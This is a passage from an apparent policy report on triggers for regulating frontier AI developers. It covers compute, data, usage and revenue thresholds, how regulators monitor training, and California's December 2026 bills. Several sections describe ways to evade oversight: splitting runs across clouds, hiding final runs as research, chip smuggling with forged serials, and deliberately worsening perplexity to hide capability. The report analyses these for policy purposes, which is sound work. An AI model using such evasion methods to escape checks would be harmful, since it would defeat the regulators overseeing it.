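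The revenue condition has a sensible purpose here. If an outside audit cost $5 million a year, it would take 2.5 per cent of the developer's $200 million revenue, but less than 0.01 per cent of Anthropic's at its third-quarter pace. The EU has no revenue condition, which may be a problem for Moonshot, because K3 probably exceeds the EU's threshold and the company's profits haven't matched the attention it has received. Both approaches have drawbacks, because the state laws excuse a developer whose model may be as dangerous as a larger company's, while the EU may require safety work that the developer can't pay for.

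A developer that gives away its weights can still have a large revenue. Amazon's Ergo is free to download, yet the company's revenue is far above $500 million. If Ergo's training exceeded 10^26 operations, Amazon would count as a large developer under all three state laws and could easily pay for the audits. Its profit has moved from the model to hosting and chips, but Amazon still earns it.

### Who can still intervene after release

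The developer of a closed model can correct, restrict or withdraw it. Moonshot gave up most of that control over K3.1 Pro when it published the weights, a release that TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November. If testers discovered a serious danger, Moonshot could remove the model from its own service and ask hosts to do the same, but every downloaded copy would still work. The FRONTIER Act's suspension power would have the same limit. Any safeguard that has to reach every copy must be in place before release, as Moonshot's removal of the hacking data was.

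A compute trigger takes effect early, so a law can require testing while the weights are still private. This timing is more valuable for open-weight models, because a trigger based on users or revenue would take effect only after thousands of people had downloaded the model.

A licence can preserve a little of the developer's control over an open-weight model. Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3 requires a security review before a hosting company with more than $10 billion in revenue can offer the model commercially. That gives Z.ai a chance to check how the largest cloud companies will run it. Smaller hosts need no review, and criminals would ignore the licence.

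A model's large size gives regulators more help, at least for now. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and analysts told Reuters that few customers are likely to run it on their own infrastructure. Most will use a hosting company, which can suspend an abusive account or remove the model. In this case, open release has spread the power to intervene among a dozen or so companies, few enough for a regulator to contact them all quickly. Those companies also earn much of the revenue.

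A determined group could still run the model itself. At four bits per parameter, K3's weights would take up about 1.4 terabytes, roughly the memory of 18 H100 chips. With room for the model to work in, 24 chips might be enough, and they would rent for about $66 an hour. A small business would have little reason to rent them when it can buy K3's output by the token, but for a well-funded attacker the expense is minor. The company renting out the chips could cut the group off if it could tell what the group was using them for.

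### Who keeps records

A developer that runs its own service for a closed model can count every token and trace it to an account. When other companies host an open-weight model, they hold those records instead, and the developer may not know how many people use the model. DeepSeek has no right under the MIT licence to ask a host how many V4 Pro tokens it sold.

Royalties give Moonshot and the companies that host K3 a reason to keep better records. Moonshot can't calculate its share of K3 revenue without knowing what the hosts sold, and Reuters reports that its talks with the cloud companies had not settled issues including data access and the auditing of token use. Together AI sells mainly by the token, so its K3 revenue is fairly simple to work out. Amazon and Microsoft, as Wallstreetcn points out, often sell large customers a package of services with discounts and reserved capacity, so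 K3's share of a contract is harder to determine. They also have to protect their customers' data from Moonshot. Monthly token totals might satisfy both sides, and a regulator could ask for the same totals to learn how widely people use a model. Since Moonshot gains from a high count and the host from a low one, a figure they both accept is likely to be more reliable than one a company reports about itself.

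The developer of an open-weight model still has the training records when other companies profit from the model. Moonshot knows how many chips it used to train K3 and for how long, whether customers buy the tokens from Moonshot, Amazon or Together AI. A regulator that needs only the total training compute can ask Moonshot for it.

That works as long as the developer exists. A company that gives away its main product and fails to earn enough elsewhere may close, and its training logs could disappear while other people keep using and modifying the model. Illinois will require large developers to keep their audit reports for a period that could outlast the developer of an open-weight model.

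## Comparing the inputs a regulator can monitor

A regulator can apply a trigger only if someone records the fact that the trigger depends on. Training compute, data, use and company finances leave very different records. For each, the regulator needs to know what the record covers, who holds it, when it becomes available, how an outsider can check it and how it can be misleading.

Compute thresholds have so far relied on developers' self-reported figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that none of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom had an independent technical way to confirm those figures or to find undeclared training runs. Several other records can help, the earliest of which date from the sale of the chips.

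### Chip sales and export records

A seller knows what kind of chips it sold, how many, and to whom. An American exporter also has to file the details of a shipment electronically before the goods leave. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls, can see those filings, but the public can't. Chip designers rarely publish exact sales, so Epoch AI estimates the number of Nvidia and AMD chips from the revenue the two companies report.

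These records become less reliable each time someone resells the chips. Nvidia's chips often pass through server makers and a few large distributors to many small resellers around the world. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates document checks as a weak safeguard on their own, because smugglers can forge papers and hide behind shell companies. The filings also total past shipments but don't list the chips now at a site. Only data centres in one authorisation programme have to keep inventory logs and report on them twice a year.

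Inspectors can visit a site and compare serial numbers with the records, but this check can fail. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme replaced machines already shipped to China with non-working replicas that had copied labels and serial numbers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to check that the equipment works, as well as reading the labels.

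Even an accurate sales record identifies only the owner of the chips, who is often not the user. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. Officials can learn from sales records which companies and countries have the capacity for a large training run well before one begins, but not who trained which model.

### Data centres seen from outside

A large data centre is hard to hide. Epoch AI finds sites using news reports and satellite images, then uses the images, building permits and company disclosures to estimate each site's power, computing capacity and cost. Most of this evidence is available during construction, before the chips are running. The analysis is difficult to repeat, however. The Federation of American Scientists points out in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* that Epoch AI's published method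 does not explain in detail how to read the images, and that the research firm SemiAnalysis sells its own model only to companies.

A site's power supply gives a rough idea of how much computing it could do. A 100-megawatt site could run about 70,000 H100 chips if each needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. At 40 per cent of their 16-bit peak speed, the chips would perform about 2.4 × 10^26 operations in 100 days. The owner could use those operations to train one model above the American threshold, to train three models below it at 8 × 10^25 each, or to answer customers' requests without training anything. The buildings would look the same from above in each case.

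An outsider also cannot assume that all the chips on a site work together. Epoch AI groups neighbouring buildings into one data centre if they share an operator or hardware owner, whether or not a network connects them.

Electricity meters add some information, because a large training run draws high, steady power for weeks, but climate simulations and other heavy scientific computing do the same. Ansari found no published study of how often a check based on power would confuse the two. Smaller runs are hard to pick out of a data centre's total load. BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day in training, an average of 150 kilowatts, which is 0.15 per cent of the load in a 100-megawatt data centre.

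### Cloud records and developers' declarations

Cloud companies come closer to observing the training itself, because their billing records grow day by day during a run. Ansari rates this kind of monitoring as ready to use.

Each cloud company's records cover only its own chips, however. If a developer split a run of 10^26 operations, the American threshold, equally among five cloud companies, each would record only 2 × 10^25. Avellar and Grunewald suggest audits in which cloud companies total each customer's operations, report them twice a year and share warning signs with each other, as banks do to detect fraud. These audits are still only a proposal. As of July 2026, American export rules did not directly regulate access to chips through the cloud, though a bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would let BIS do so.

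Small gaps in such records can hide large models. A company with 100,000 H100s has 876 million chip-hours to sell in a year. If it could not account for a fifth of them, those hours would be enough for about 2.5 × 10^26 operations at 40 per cent of peak speed, and an auditor could have missed a model well above the threshold.

Only the developer knows which operations went into which model, so its declaration is the only direct record of whether a model crossed the legal threshold. A cloud company can confirm that a customer used 3 × 10^26 operations in a year, but not whether 1.4 × 10^26 of them were used to train one model or to run hundreds of experiments. At OpenAI in 2024, final training runs took less than a tenth of spending on R&D compute, so a developer that wanted to disguise a final run as research would have a large amount of other research to hide it in.

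Checking declarations also cannot find models that nobody declared. Avellar and Grunewald recall that the International Atomic Energy Agency's early safeguards relied heavily on inspecting facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s. An AI regulator that only reviews the notifications it receives has the same weakness. If it also compares those notifications with chip sales, construction and cloud records, it has some chance of noticing a developer that never sent one.

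### Hardware checks that are not ready

Some proposals would have chips produce evidence, and location checks are the most advanced of these. A server at a known place sends a chip a message that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. If the reply arrives in 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because the signal cannot travel faster than light. A smuggler can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip seem farther away. If the check instead estimates distance from ordinary internet speeds, a fast private line could make the chip seem closer than it is. Someone who controlled the server could also falsify the measurement.

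Developers have built a rudimentary location check for the H100, and Nvidia is working on its own. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. The Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported AI chips, passed a House committee unanimously in March 2026. But the check doesn't measure what a chip computes, and it works only after someone has installed the chip and connected it.

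Other researchers are trying to recognise training from signals such as power use and network traffic. In one test that Ansari describes, a classifier identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs. That accuracy would still produce many false alarms on a general-purpose cloud. Suppose 100 of 10,000 jobs are AI training and the classifier is right 95 per cent of the time on both training and other jobs. It would correctly flag 95 jobs and wrongly flag 495, so more than four fifths of its alarms would be false. Researchers also had not systematically tested such classifiers on customers who try to disguise their work. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) addresses that problem, but is still research-stage work.

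A tamper-resistant meter inside each chip would count operations directly. H100s already have counters, but engineers built them for debugging, and the owner can access them through the chip's software. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop a secure version and another four years for enough of the new chips to enter use. If work began in January 2027, meters would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Officials would still need the developer's logs to match the operations to a model.

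| Method | Status in late 2026 | What an official can learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and export records | In use | Who bought chips, and how many | Later resale, and who uses the chips |
| Site inspections | In use for export controls | Whether the chips are there that day | What they computed |
| Satellite images and permits | In use by researchers | A site's likely capacity | What it computes |
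| Cloud billing records | Companies keep them, but do not routinely send them to regulators | Chip-hours for each customer | Private data centres, and the split between models |
| Developer declarations | In use | Training compute for each declared model | Undeclared models |
| Location checks | Prototype | Roughly where a chip is | What it computes |
| Workload classifiers | Tested with cooperative users | Whether a job looks like training | Disguised or scattered training |
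| Secure on-chip meters | Proposed | How many operations a chip performed | Which model they belong to |

### Small and scattered workloads

All these methods work best on very large training runs. The Shanghai researchers who distilled OpenAI's o1 into Qwen needed only about 2.3 × 10^19 operations for the extra training. One server with eight H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed could do that in two hours, for about $44 at October's rental price. Thomson Reuters trained its legal model for three weeks on at most 368 chips, which would be hard to notice at a site with 70,000.

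Developers can also spread a training run over distant sites. Large runs tend to be in one place because training normally needs fast connections between chips, but newer methods exchange data less often. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Training a model of that size on a trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^22 operations, far below any threshold for frontier models. These methods will matter more to regulators if they work for runs a thousand times larger.

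Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that some of the most worrying uses, such as weapons development, may not need exceptional amounts of compute. A determined group could use chips it already has at home or buy smuggled ones. Better monitoring would make a compute threshold harder to evade, but it wouldn't catch a group that never reaches the threshold.

### Training data

Data is easy to count because the developer's logs record the number of tokens, and an official can check that number against the compute used. If a company declares 3 trillion tokens for a dense model with 100 billion parameters, training should have taken about 1.8 × 10^24 operations. Chip-hours equivalent to 6 × 10^24 operations would suggest that the company used closer to 10 trillion tokens or did not declare another stage of training.

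The number of training tokens is a poor guide to what a model learned. Ten trillion tokens can include the same pages many times, while a few thousand well-chosen solutions can noticeably improve a model's reasoning. Data quality has no common unit, because the value of an example depends on the task and on what the model can already do.

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content when they put a new model on the market. The template covers public and private datasets, websites, user data and synthetic data, and how the developer respected copyright and removed illegal material. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for these summaries in January 2026 and found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). The duty had applied to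 new models since August 2025, but the Commission could not yet enforce it.

They did find four summaries and a similar document from Microsoft, and scored each on up to 242 points. Apertus, a family of models from the Swiss AI Initiative, scored 93 per cent for transparency. Microsoft's document for Phi-4 scored 33 per cent. Microsoft had answered a question about its use of public data by saying that it follows the laws on personal information. A high score means that a developer filled in the form clearly and fully, but it is not evidence that the answers are true, because the scoring did not involve inspecting the datasets. Bria, a company that trains on licensed data, scored 87 per cent partly because the template requires relatively little information about such data.

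California has required similar summaries since January 2026. The law calls for a high-level description, which does not have to include a searchable list of works, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). An illustrator might learn where a dataset came from and when the developer collected it, but not whether it contains a particular drawing. xAI is challenging the law in court, arguing in part that it exposes trade secrets, and the appeal court had not ruled by 28 November.

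Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, calls the early disclosures vague. OpenAI's disclosure, for example, lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers, a description that would fit most of its competitors. Copyright lawsuits give developers a reason to reveal as little as possible. Orr doubts that longer lists would solve the problem, because they leave out the decisions behind the dataset. Several leading companies collect web pages with their own crawlers, and outsiders don't know how those crawlers choose which pages to visit.

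Licensing contracts are firmer evidence, since the supplier and the developer both hold a copy and the payments appear in both companies' accounts. A regulator with the power to demand these contracts could see them before training begins. But a contract doesn't show whether the developer actually used the data. A company also needs no contract for data it already owns, such as the Westlaw archive, and may have none for pages collected from the open web.

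An auditor with access to the dataset can take a random sample. If one document in 10,000 contains dangerous biological information, a sample of 10,000 has a 63 per cent chance of including at least one such document, and a sample of 30,000 has a 95 per cent chance. If the rate is one in a million, the auditor needs about 3 million documents for the same 95 per cent chance. Software can search 3 million documents, but only for material the auditor knows how to recognise.

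The auditor also has to know that the developer trained the model on this dataset. A developer could record a digital fingerprint of the files before training, so that any later change could be detected. To connect the files to the model, it would also have to save copies of the weights during training and record which data came after each copy, so that an auditor could repeat parts of the run. Ansari considers this method to be at the research stage.

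The origin of data becomes harder to trace each time someone copies or combines it. A web page may contain text written by a model without its publisher knowing. An auditor who reads private data, such as users' conversations or a hospital's records, also intrudes on the people in it. Regulators will therefore learn more from narrow questions about data than from asking how much data a developer used. They could ask whether a developer trained on data about hacking, as Moonshot did before removing it from K3.1 Pro's training. President Biden's order used data this way when it set a lower compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

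### Applications and their users

The operator of an application can count its users, requests and tokens, but only after release. An outsider can compare the operator's user figures with app-store or web-traffic data, or ask an auditor to examine the accounts. The main difficulty is deciding what to count, because one customer may be a whole company and one user may run hundreds of agents. If each combination of document and question takes 10,000 tokens, one full-sized CoCounsel review would process 10 billion tokens, as many as a million people using 10,000 each.

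Sector regulators know more about the harm. A medical regulator can ask how a diagnostic tool performs on patients, and a bank supervisor can inspect how a lender uses a credit model. They often already have inspection powers, but they see the finished product, and its supplier may know little about the underlying model. In the EU, many of the national authorities that will supervise such uses are not ready. Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, reports that only eight member states had given the Commission their contact points by March 2026, seven months after the deadline. The main duties for stand-alone high-risk systems now begin in December 2027.

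Incident reports reveal failures that nobody anticipated, but the harm may already have happened. They also depend on someone noticing the failure and telling the regulator. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they have had, where these affected the EU and what they changed afterwards (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

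The number of incident reports can also mislead. If two companies each have 100 incidents, and one detects 80 while the other detects 20, the more careful company will appear four times as dangerous. An official should look at how each company finds incidents before comparing totals. The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models, has also opened channels for whistleblowers, the public and companies that build on others' models, so it no longer has to rely only on the developer.

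Logs offer the most detail. An operator can record which model answered, which tools an agent used and what it did with them, then use the record to reconstruct an incident. *Beyond Training*, also by Ansari, warns that the commercial tools for such monitoring are adequate only if the operator cooperates and the user is not very capable. A user can spread a suspicious job over many accounts, and a dishonest operator can misstate which model it is running. None of the twenty methods in the survey was adequate against an operator with a state's resources.

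Regulators lose almost all of this information when someone runs an open-weight model on a private machine. A model-sharing site can count downloads, but one download might be copied to a thousand computers or never run. Officials may learn of such use only from its effects, perhaps when a victim reports an attack, and even then they may be unable to identify the model.

### Company accounts and inside access

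Revenue is the best documented of these inputs. Companies calculate it every year, independent auditors check it, and listed companies publish it. Private companies often don't, so a regulator may need the power to demand their accounts. A regulator can usually get a reliable figure within months of the year's end, though a fast-growing company's figure may already be badly out of date.

Accounting choices can still determine which side of a threshold a company falls on. Suppose customers pay $550 million for a developer's models through cloud marketplaces that keep 20 per cent. Depending on its contracts, the developer might report revenue of $550 million or $440 million. Only the first figure would bring it into the heavier tier of the three state laws, although its models would be the same in both cases.

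AI spending is easier to dispute than revenue. Under the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion condition, for example, how a company accounts for chip purchases could decide its tier. A company might buy $600 million of chips at the start of the 36-month period and spend $550 million on everything else. If it counts the full price of the chips, the total is $1.15 billion. If it spreads their cost over six years, half falls within the period and the total is $850 million. A rule based on spending needs to specify which method applies.

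Evaluators who work inside a company can examine evidence that no outside record contains. They can compare training logs with chip-hours, ask engineers about abandoned runs and test models before release. But they may not be free to publish everything they find. For example, Anthropic redacted parts of METR's study of the company. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over publication because they worried about trade secrets.

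A company can also withdraw access it granted voluntarily. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment on independent audits and internal controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the commitment as part of a self-regulatory approach. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examines California's SB 53, which leaves companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence. It concludes that the state needs stronger outside evaluation to check those disclosures. An evaluator inside the company is most useful to a regulator if the law guarantees access and the evaluator can send officials confidential findings that the public version omits.

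### What 36 people can check

The European Commission has strong legal powers over AI developers but few people to use them. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff days before the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that about three new models a month will pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations through the end of 2028.

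Suppose all 36 worked on evaluations in teams of six, and each team needed two months to examine a model properly. They could examine 36 models a year, just enough for three new ones a month. Nobody would be left to retest updated models, investigate incidents or look for developers that never notified the Commission. If each examination took four months, half the new models would go unchecked. That share would rise to three quarters at the upper end of the forecast, about six new models a month.

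Written questions take less work than evaluations. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its new powers took effect. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, notes that developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions. But officials still have to decide whether the answers are true. Uuk describes the open letter in which three civil-society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged the EU to build its own capacity to verify compute use and evaluation results, because the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare.

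BIS, the American export control agency, has a similar problem. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for it in the 2027 financial year, but Avellar and Grunewald expect it to be short of resources even if Congress grants the request. They propose letting BIS accredit private auditors to do much of the checking. No such system exists yet, and it would need rules to keep auditors independent of the companies that pay them.

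Caputo asked in early 2025 how the AI Office would divide its scarce resources if more companies became capable of building frontier models. The office could sensibly start with the quick comparisons. Software can compare declared compute with cloud bills for every developer, and staff can then examine the cases that don't match, along with a few chosen at random. If the office picked a fifth of developers at random each year, a company that under-reported every year would have about an even chance of being selected within three years. Data audits and model evaluations take specialists much longer, so the office must use them in fewer cases.

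### Scores on the six tests

The table scores each input as good, fair or poor on the six tests for a legal trigger. The scores are judgements, and adding them up would be misleading because a failure to track risk matters more than an inconvenient record. Company finances are the easiest input to check, but they are among the worst guides to what a model can do. Compute is the only input with no poor scores, though it scores only fair on outside checks as long as regulators lack routine access to cloud records.

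| Test | Training compute | Training data | Use of applications | Company revenue and spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks risk | Fair: more compute usually brings more capability, but better methods, distillation and inference weaken the link | Poor: the amount of data is a weak guide to ability, though certain kinds are a warning sign | Fair: wide use makes a fault more harmful, but one user can do great damage | Poor: a company can earn or spend a lot without building a dangerous model |
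| Spares low-risk firms | Good: few small firms can pay for the largest runs, though costs are falling | Poor: small firms can collect huge amounts of web text | Fair: small services stay below a user threshold, but popular harmless ones do not | Fair: small firms stay out, but large firms with harmless models may not |
| Developer can measure it | Good: logs and simple formulas give a usable estimate | Fair: tokens are countable, but quality and origin are not | Fair: operators can count their own users, but not those who run private copies | Good: revenue is already in the accounts, though AI spending needs a definition |
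| Known before harm | Good: developers plan large runs in advance | Fair: developers choose much of the data early, but public summaries come at release | Poor: users and incidents appear only after a model is in use | Fair: last year's accounts exist, but may miss a fast-growing laboratory |
| Outsiders can check it | Fair: cloud bills help, but not with private data centres or the split between models | Poor: auditors need private files and proof that the developer used them | Fair: hosted services keep logs, but private machines leave officials almost nothing | Good: auditors already check revenue, though spending is easier to dispute |
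| Hard to avoid without a weaker model | Fair: less compute usually means less capability, unless the developer starts from another model | Poor: a developer can remove duplicates or use fewer, better examples | Poor: releasing the weights moves users elsewhere and leaves the model unchanged | Poor: revenue can move to hosts while the model stays the same |

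## Writing the trigger and keeping it current

A lawmaker drafting a trigger has to choose which facts to use and how to combine them. A rule that requires two facts at once, such as high training compute and high revenue, covers fewer harmless companies than a rule that requires either one, but it also misses more of the dangerous models.

The numbers in a trigger matter as much as its structure. In July 2025, California's Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added a $100 million revenue condition to the SB 53 bill to avoid overburdening small start-ups. The final law raised this to $500 million. A developer with $300 million in revenue would have counted as large under the committee's version but has only the basic duties under the law.

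### Triggers based on the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for entity-based triggers, which would apply frontier rules to the companies that spend the most on AI research and development instead of to individual models. They argued that much of the danger depends on how a company behaves across all its work, including how it protects its research secrets and uses models internally.

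A trigger based on total research spending also covers work that a count of training compute leaves out, because final training runs are a small part of what a developer spends on computing. Some duties, such as a limit on the share of computing that a developer may use for research, make sense only for a company and not for a single model.

A spending trigger also covers a new laboratory sooner than a revenue trigger does. A laboratory that spends $150 million of its investors' money each month passes $1 billion in its seventh month, even if it has nothing to sell.

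This approach can miss small developers that build capable models. A company with a research budget of $300 million can start from open weights or distil a stronger model and still fall below a $1 billion trigger. The gap widens over time. The computation a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years. If better methods also cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, $1 billion of computing would achieve after two years what took about $17 billion at the start.

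Dangerous abilities will probably appear first at the companies that spend the most, which gives officials some warning before smaller companies catch up. But the warning may last only a few months, judging by how quickly open models have matched closed ones on some tests.

### Measured capability and perplexity

A law could instead apply to models that reach a certain level of capability, as the EU's AI Act formally does already. The Act classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Training compute above 10^25 operations only creates a presumption that the model meets this standard. The presumption is needed because capabilities can't be tested until the model exists.

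In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity as a measure of progress that developers could share. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text it has not seen:

log-perplexity = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

Here n is the number of tokens in the test text, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the model gives every correct token a probability of one half, its log-perplexity is 0.69 and its perplexity is 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower values are better. The pretraining loss discussed earlier is log-perplexity measured before later training.

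Pachocki wants developers to agree on development limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. These limits are not legal triggers, but a law could use the same numbers to decide which models need more scrutiny.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December with three objections, one of which was that perplexity misses the gains from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports his example of GPT-4o and o1, two OpenAI models with almost the same loss that scored 127 and 142.5 on a capability index. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that o3 scored 149 at roughly the same loss. A limit on loss would also have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, which is more capable.

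Kaplan's second objection is that a developer can make its loss look worse without making the model weaker. Suppose one token in every hundred is of a kind that the model normally predicts with a probability of one half, and the developer arranges for the model to give those tokens a probability of one in a million. The log-perplexity rises by:

0.01 × (ln 0.5 − ln 0.000001) ≈ 0.13

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by only 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. If the units are the same, the trick would hide ten months of progress at the recent rate, or six years at the older one. The developer might then restore the missing tokens with a little further training.

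*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero. Auditors would notice that, but a developer could use a subtler method, such as changing how the model divides text into tokens or training it to predict several tokens at once. Auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities the developer had hidden.

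Third, a limit on pretraining loss would encourage developers to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has thousands of simulated tasks for this kind of training, and that it has some evidence that faulty tasks contributed to recent incidents.

These are good reasons not to rely on perplexity alone, but compute has some of the same weaknesses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, reports Kaplan's view that training compute is a much worse guide to capability than loss. This is plausible because loss reflects improvements in data and methods that a count of operations misses. A developer can also forecast loss before the model is finished, using smaller runs with the same method.

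However, a legal trigger based on perplexity would be harder to check than one based on compute. An official can compare a compute total with a cloud bill, but needs access to the model to confirm its perplexity. Developers would also need a common test text. OpenAI used part of its own code, which other companies can't see. Publishing that code would be unwise, since models could then train on it. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could produce a shared test fairly easily.

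The two measures work better in sequence. A compute threshold could determine which developers must report perplexity and test results, and those results could determine which of them owe heavier duties. Kaplan's proposed additions to perplexity (a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research) would suit the second stage.

### Designation by a regulator

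The EU also lets officials decide individual cases. The European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII of the AI Act lists the criteria:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or evidence of it such as cost, time or energy use
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
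- its results in tests, including how independently it can work and which tools it can use
- its reach among businesses, which the Act presumes to be high once it is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU
- its number of registered end users

With this list, the Commission could designate a model that was trained with 8 × 10^24 operations and learned most of its abilities from a stronger model. A fixed compute threshold low enough to cover that model would also cover many harmless models trained with the same amount of compute.

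But designation is slow and hard for developers to predict. Officials need evidence that the model's developer had no duty to report, and the AI Office's small evaluation unit has little time to look for it. The two criteria based on registered users also fit open-weight models poorly, because people who download the weights do not register with the developer. Designation is useful for exceptions, but the Commission could not use it to examine every model on the market.

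### California's two December bills

On 7 December 2026, the first day of California's new legislative session, lawmakers introduced two bills that would change which developers the state regulates. Neither is law yet. Attorney General Rob Bonta is a sponsor of both.

AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would rewrite SB 53. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the bill would lower the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations, strengthen enforcement and treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. It would also place evaluators inside companies. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that the state would assign those evaluators to large frontier developers, and that its Office of Emergency Services could order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release.

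SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, combines a spending trigger with a compute threshold. Under the bill, a "very large frontier developer" is one that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past 12 months and has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Analyzing SB 27*, 2026). The spending total covers computing and staff pay. State Senator Josh Becker, who introduced the bill, says it would apply to the five fastest-moving laboratories (Focal News, *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI*, 2026).

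Under the bill, these developers could use only a set percentage of their computing for frontier research, including training, experiments and running AI agents. They would also have to wait for a set period after last changing a frontier model's weights before using it to automate their own research. During the wait they could still train the model, test it, sell access to it and use it for safety work. The bill leaves both the percentage and the waiting period blank.

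Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, imagine a company that uses 66 per cent of its computing for capabilities research. Capping that share at 20 per cent would cut its research computing by about 70 per cent if its total computing stayed the same. If the company then doubled its data centres, it could double its research computing without breaking the limit.

Lifland and colleagues support SB 27 and have advised one of its sponsors, but they think the 10^25 threshold could undermine it. Both limits exempt models trained with less compute than that. They argue that, with current methods, a newly trained model under the threshold can probably outperform a larger model several months old, so a company could do its research with the smaller model and never wait. They recommend removing or revising the exemption.

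The exemption may also affect which companies the bill covers, because only research on models above 10^25 operations counts toward the $1 billion spending threshold. A company could fall below the threshold by moving enough of its experiments to smaller models, without reducing its total spending.

Counting the research share is difficult too. The bill counts operations and lets each developer choose how to measure them. Suppose a company uses 100,000 chips for research and 100,000 identical chips to serve customers. Research makes up 50 per cent of the total if the company counts all the chips at their 16-bit speed, but 33 per cent if it counts the customer chips at their 8-bit speed, which is twice as high, even though the chips do the same work in both cases. Dean and Larsen propose that companies log chip-hours for every job instead. They estimate that strong auditing could keep the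 error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried to cheat.

Lifland and colleagues point out that independent checks of the companies' compute reports would begin only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap takes effect. The cap's start date, 1 April 2027, is also ambitious. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) explains that California laws ordinarily take effect in the January after they pass. A bill usually needs a two-thirds vote to take effect sooner. Newsweek reports that the draft Great American AI Act would override state laws on model development for three years if Congress passed it as written.

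### Four rules and five developers

The example below uses five invented companies. The efficient laboratory's methods are five times better than the closed laboratory's, so the two laboratories' models are about equally capable. The application firm adapted the start-up's open-weight model, and the cloud host sells access to the same model.

| Developer | Largest model it trained | Annual revenue | Annual frontier research spending |
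|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratory | 3 × 10^26 | $8 billion | $6 billion |
| Efficient closed laboratory | 6 × 10^25 | $3 billion | $2 billion |
| Open-weight start-up | 4 × 10^25 | $40 million | $300 million |
| Application firm | Added 10^23 to the start-up's model | $2 billion | Almost none |
| Cloud host | None | $30 billion | None |

If the law is meant to make developers test powerful new models before release, it should cover the two laboratories and the start-up, but not the application firm or the cloud host.

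| Developer | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 and revenue above $500 million | Above 10^26 or revenue above $500 million | SB 27's definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratory | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Efficient closed laboratory | Covered | **Missed** | Covered | Covered |
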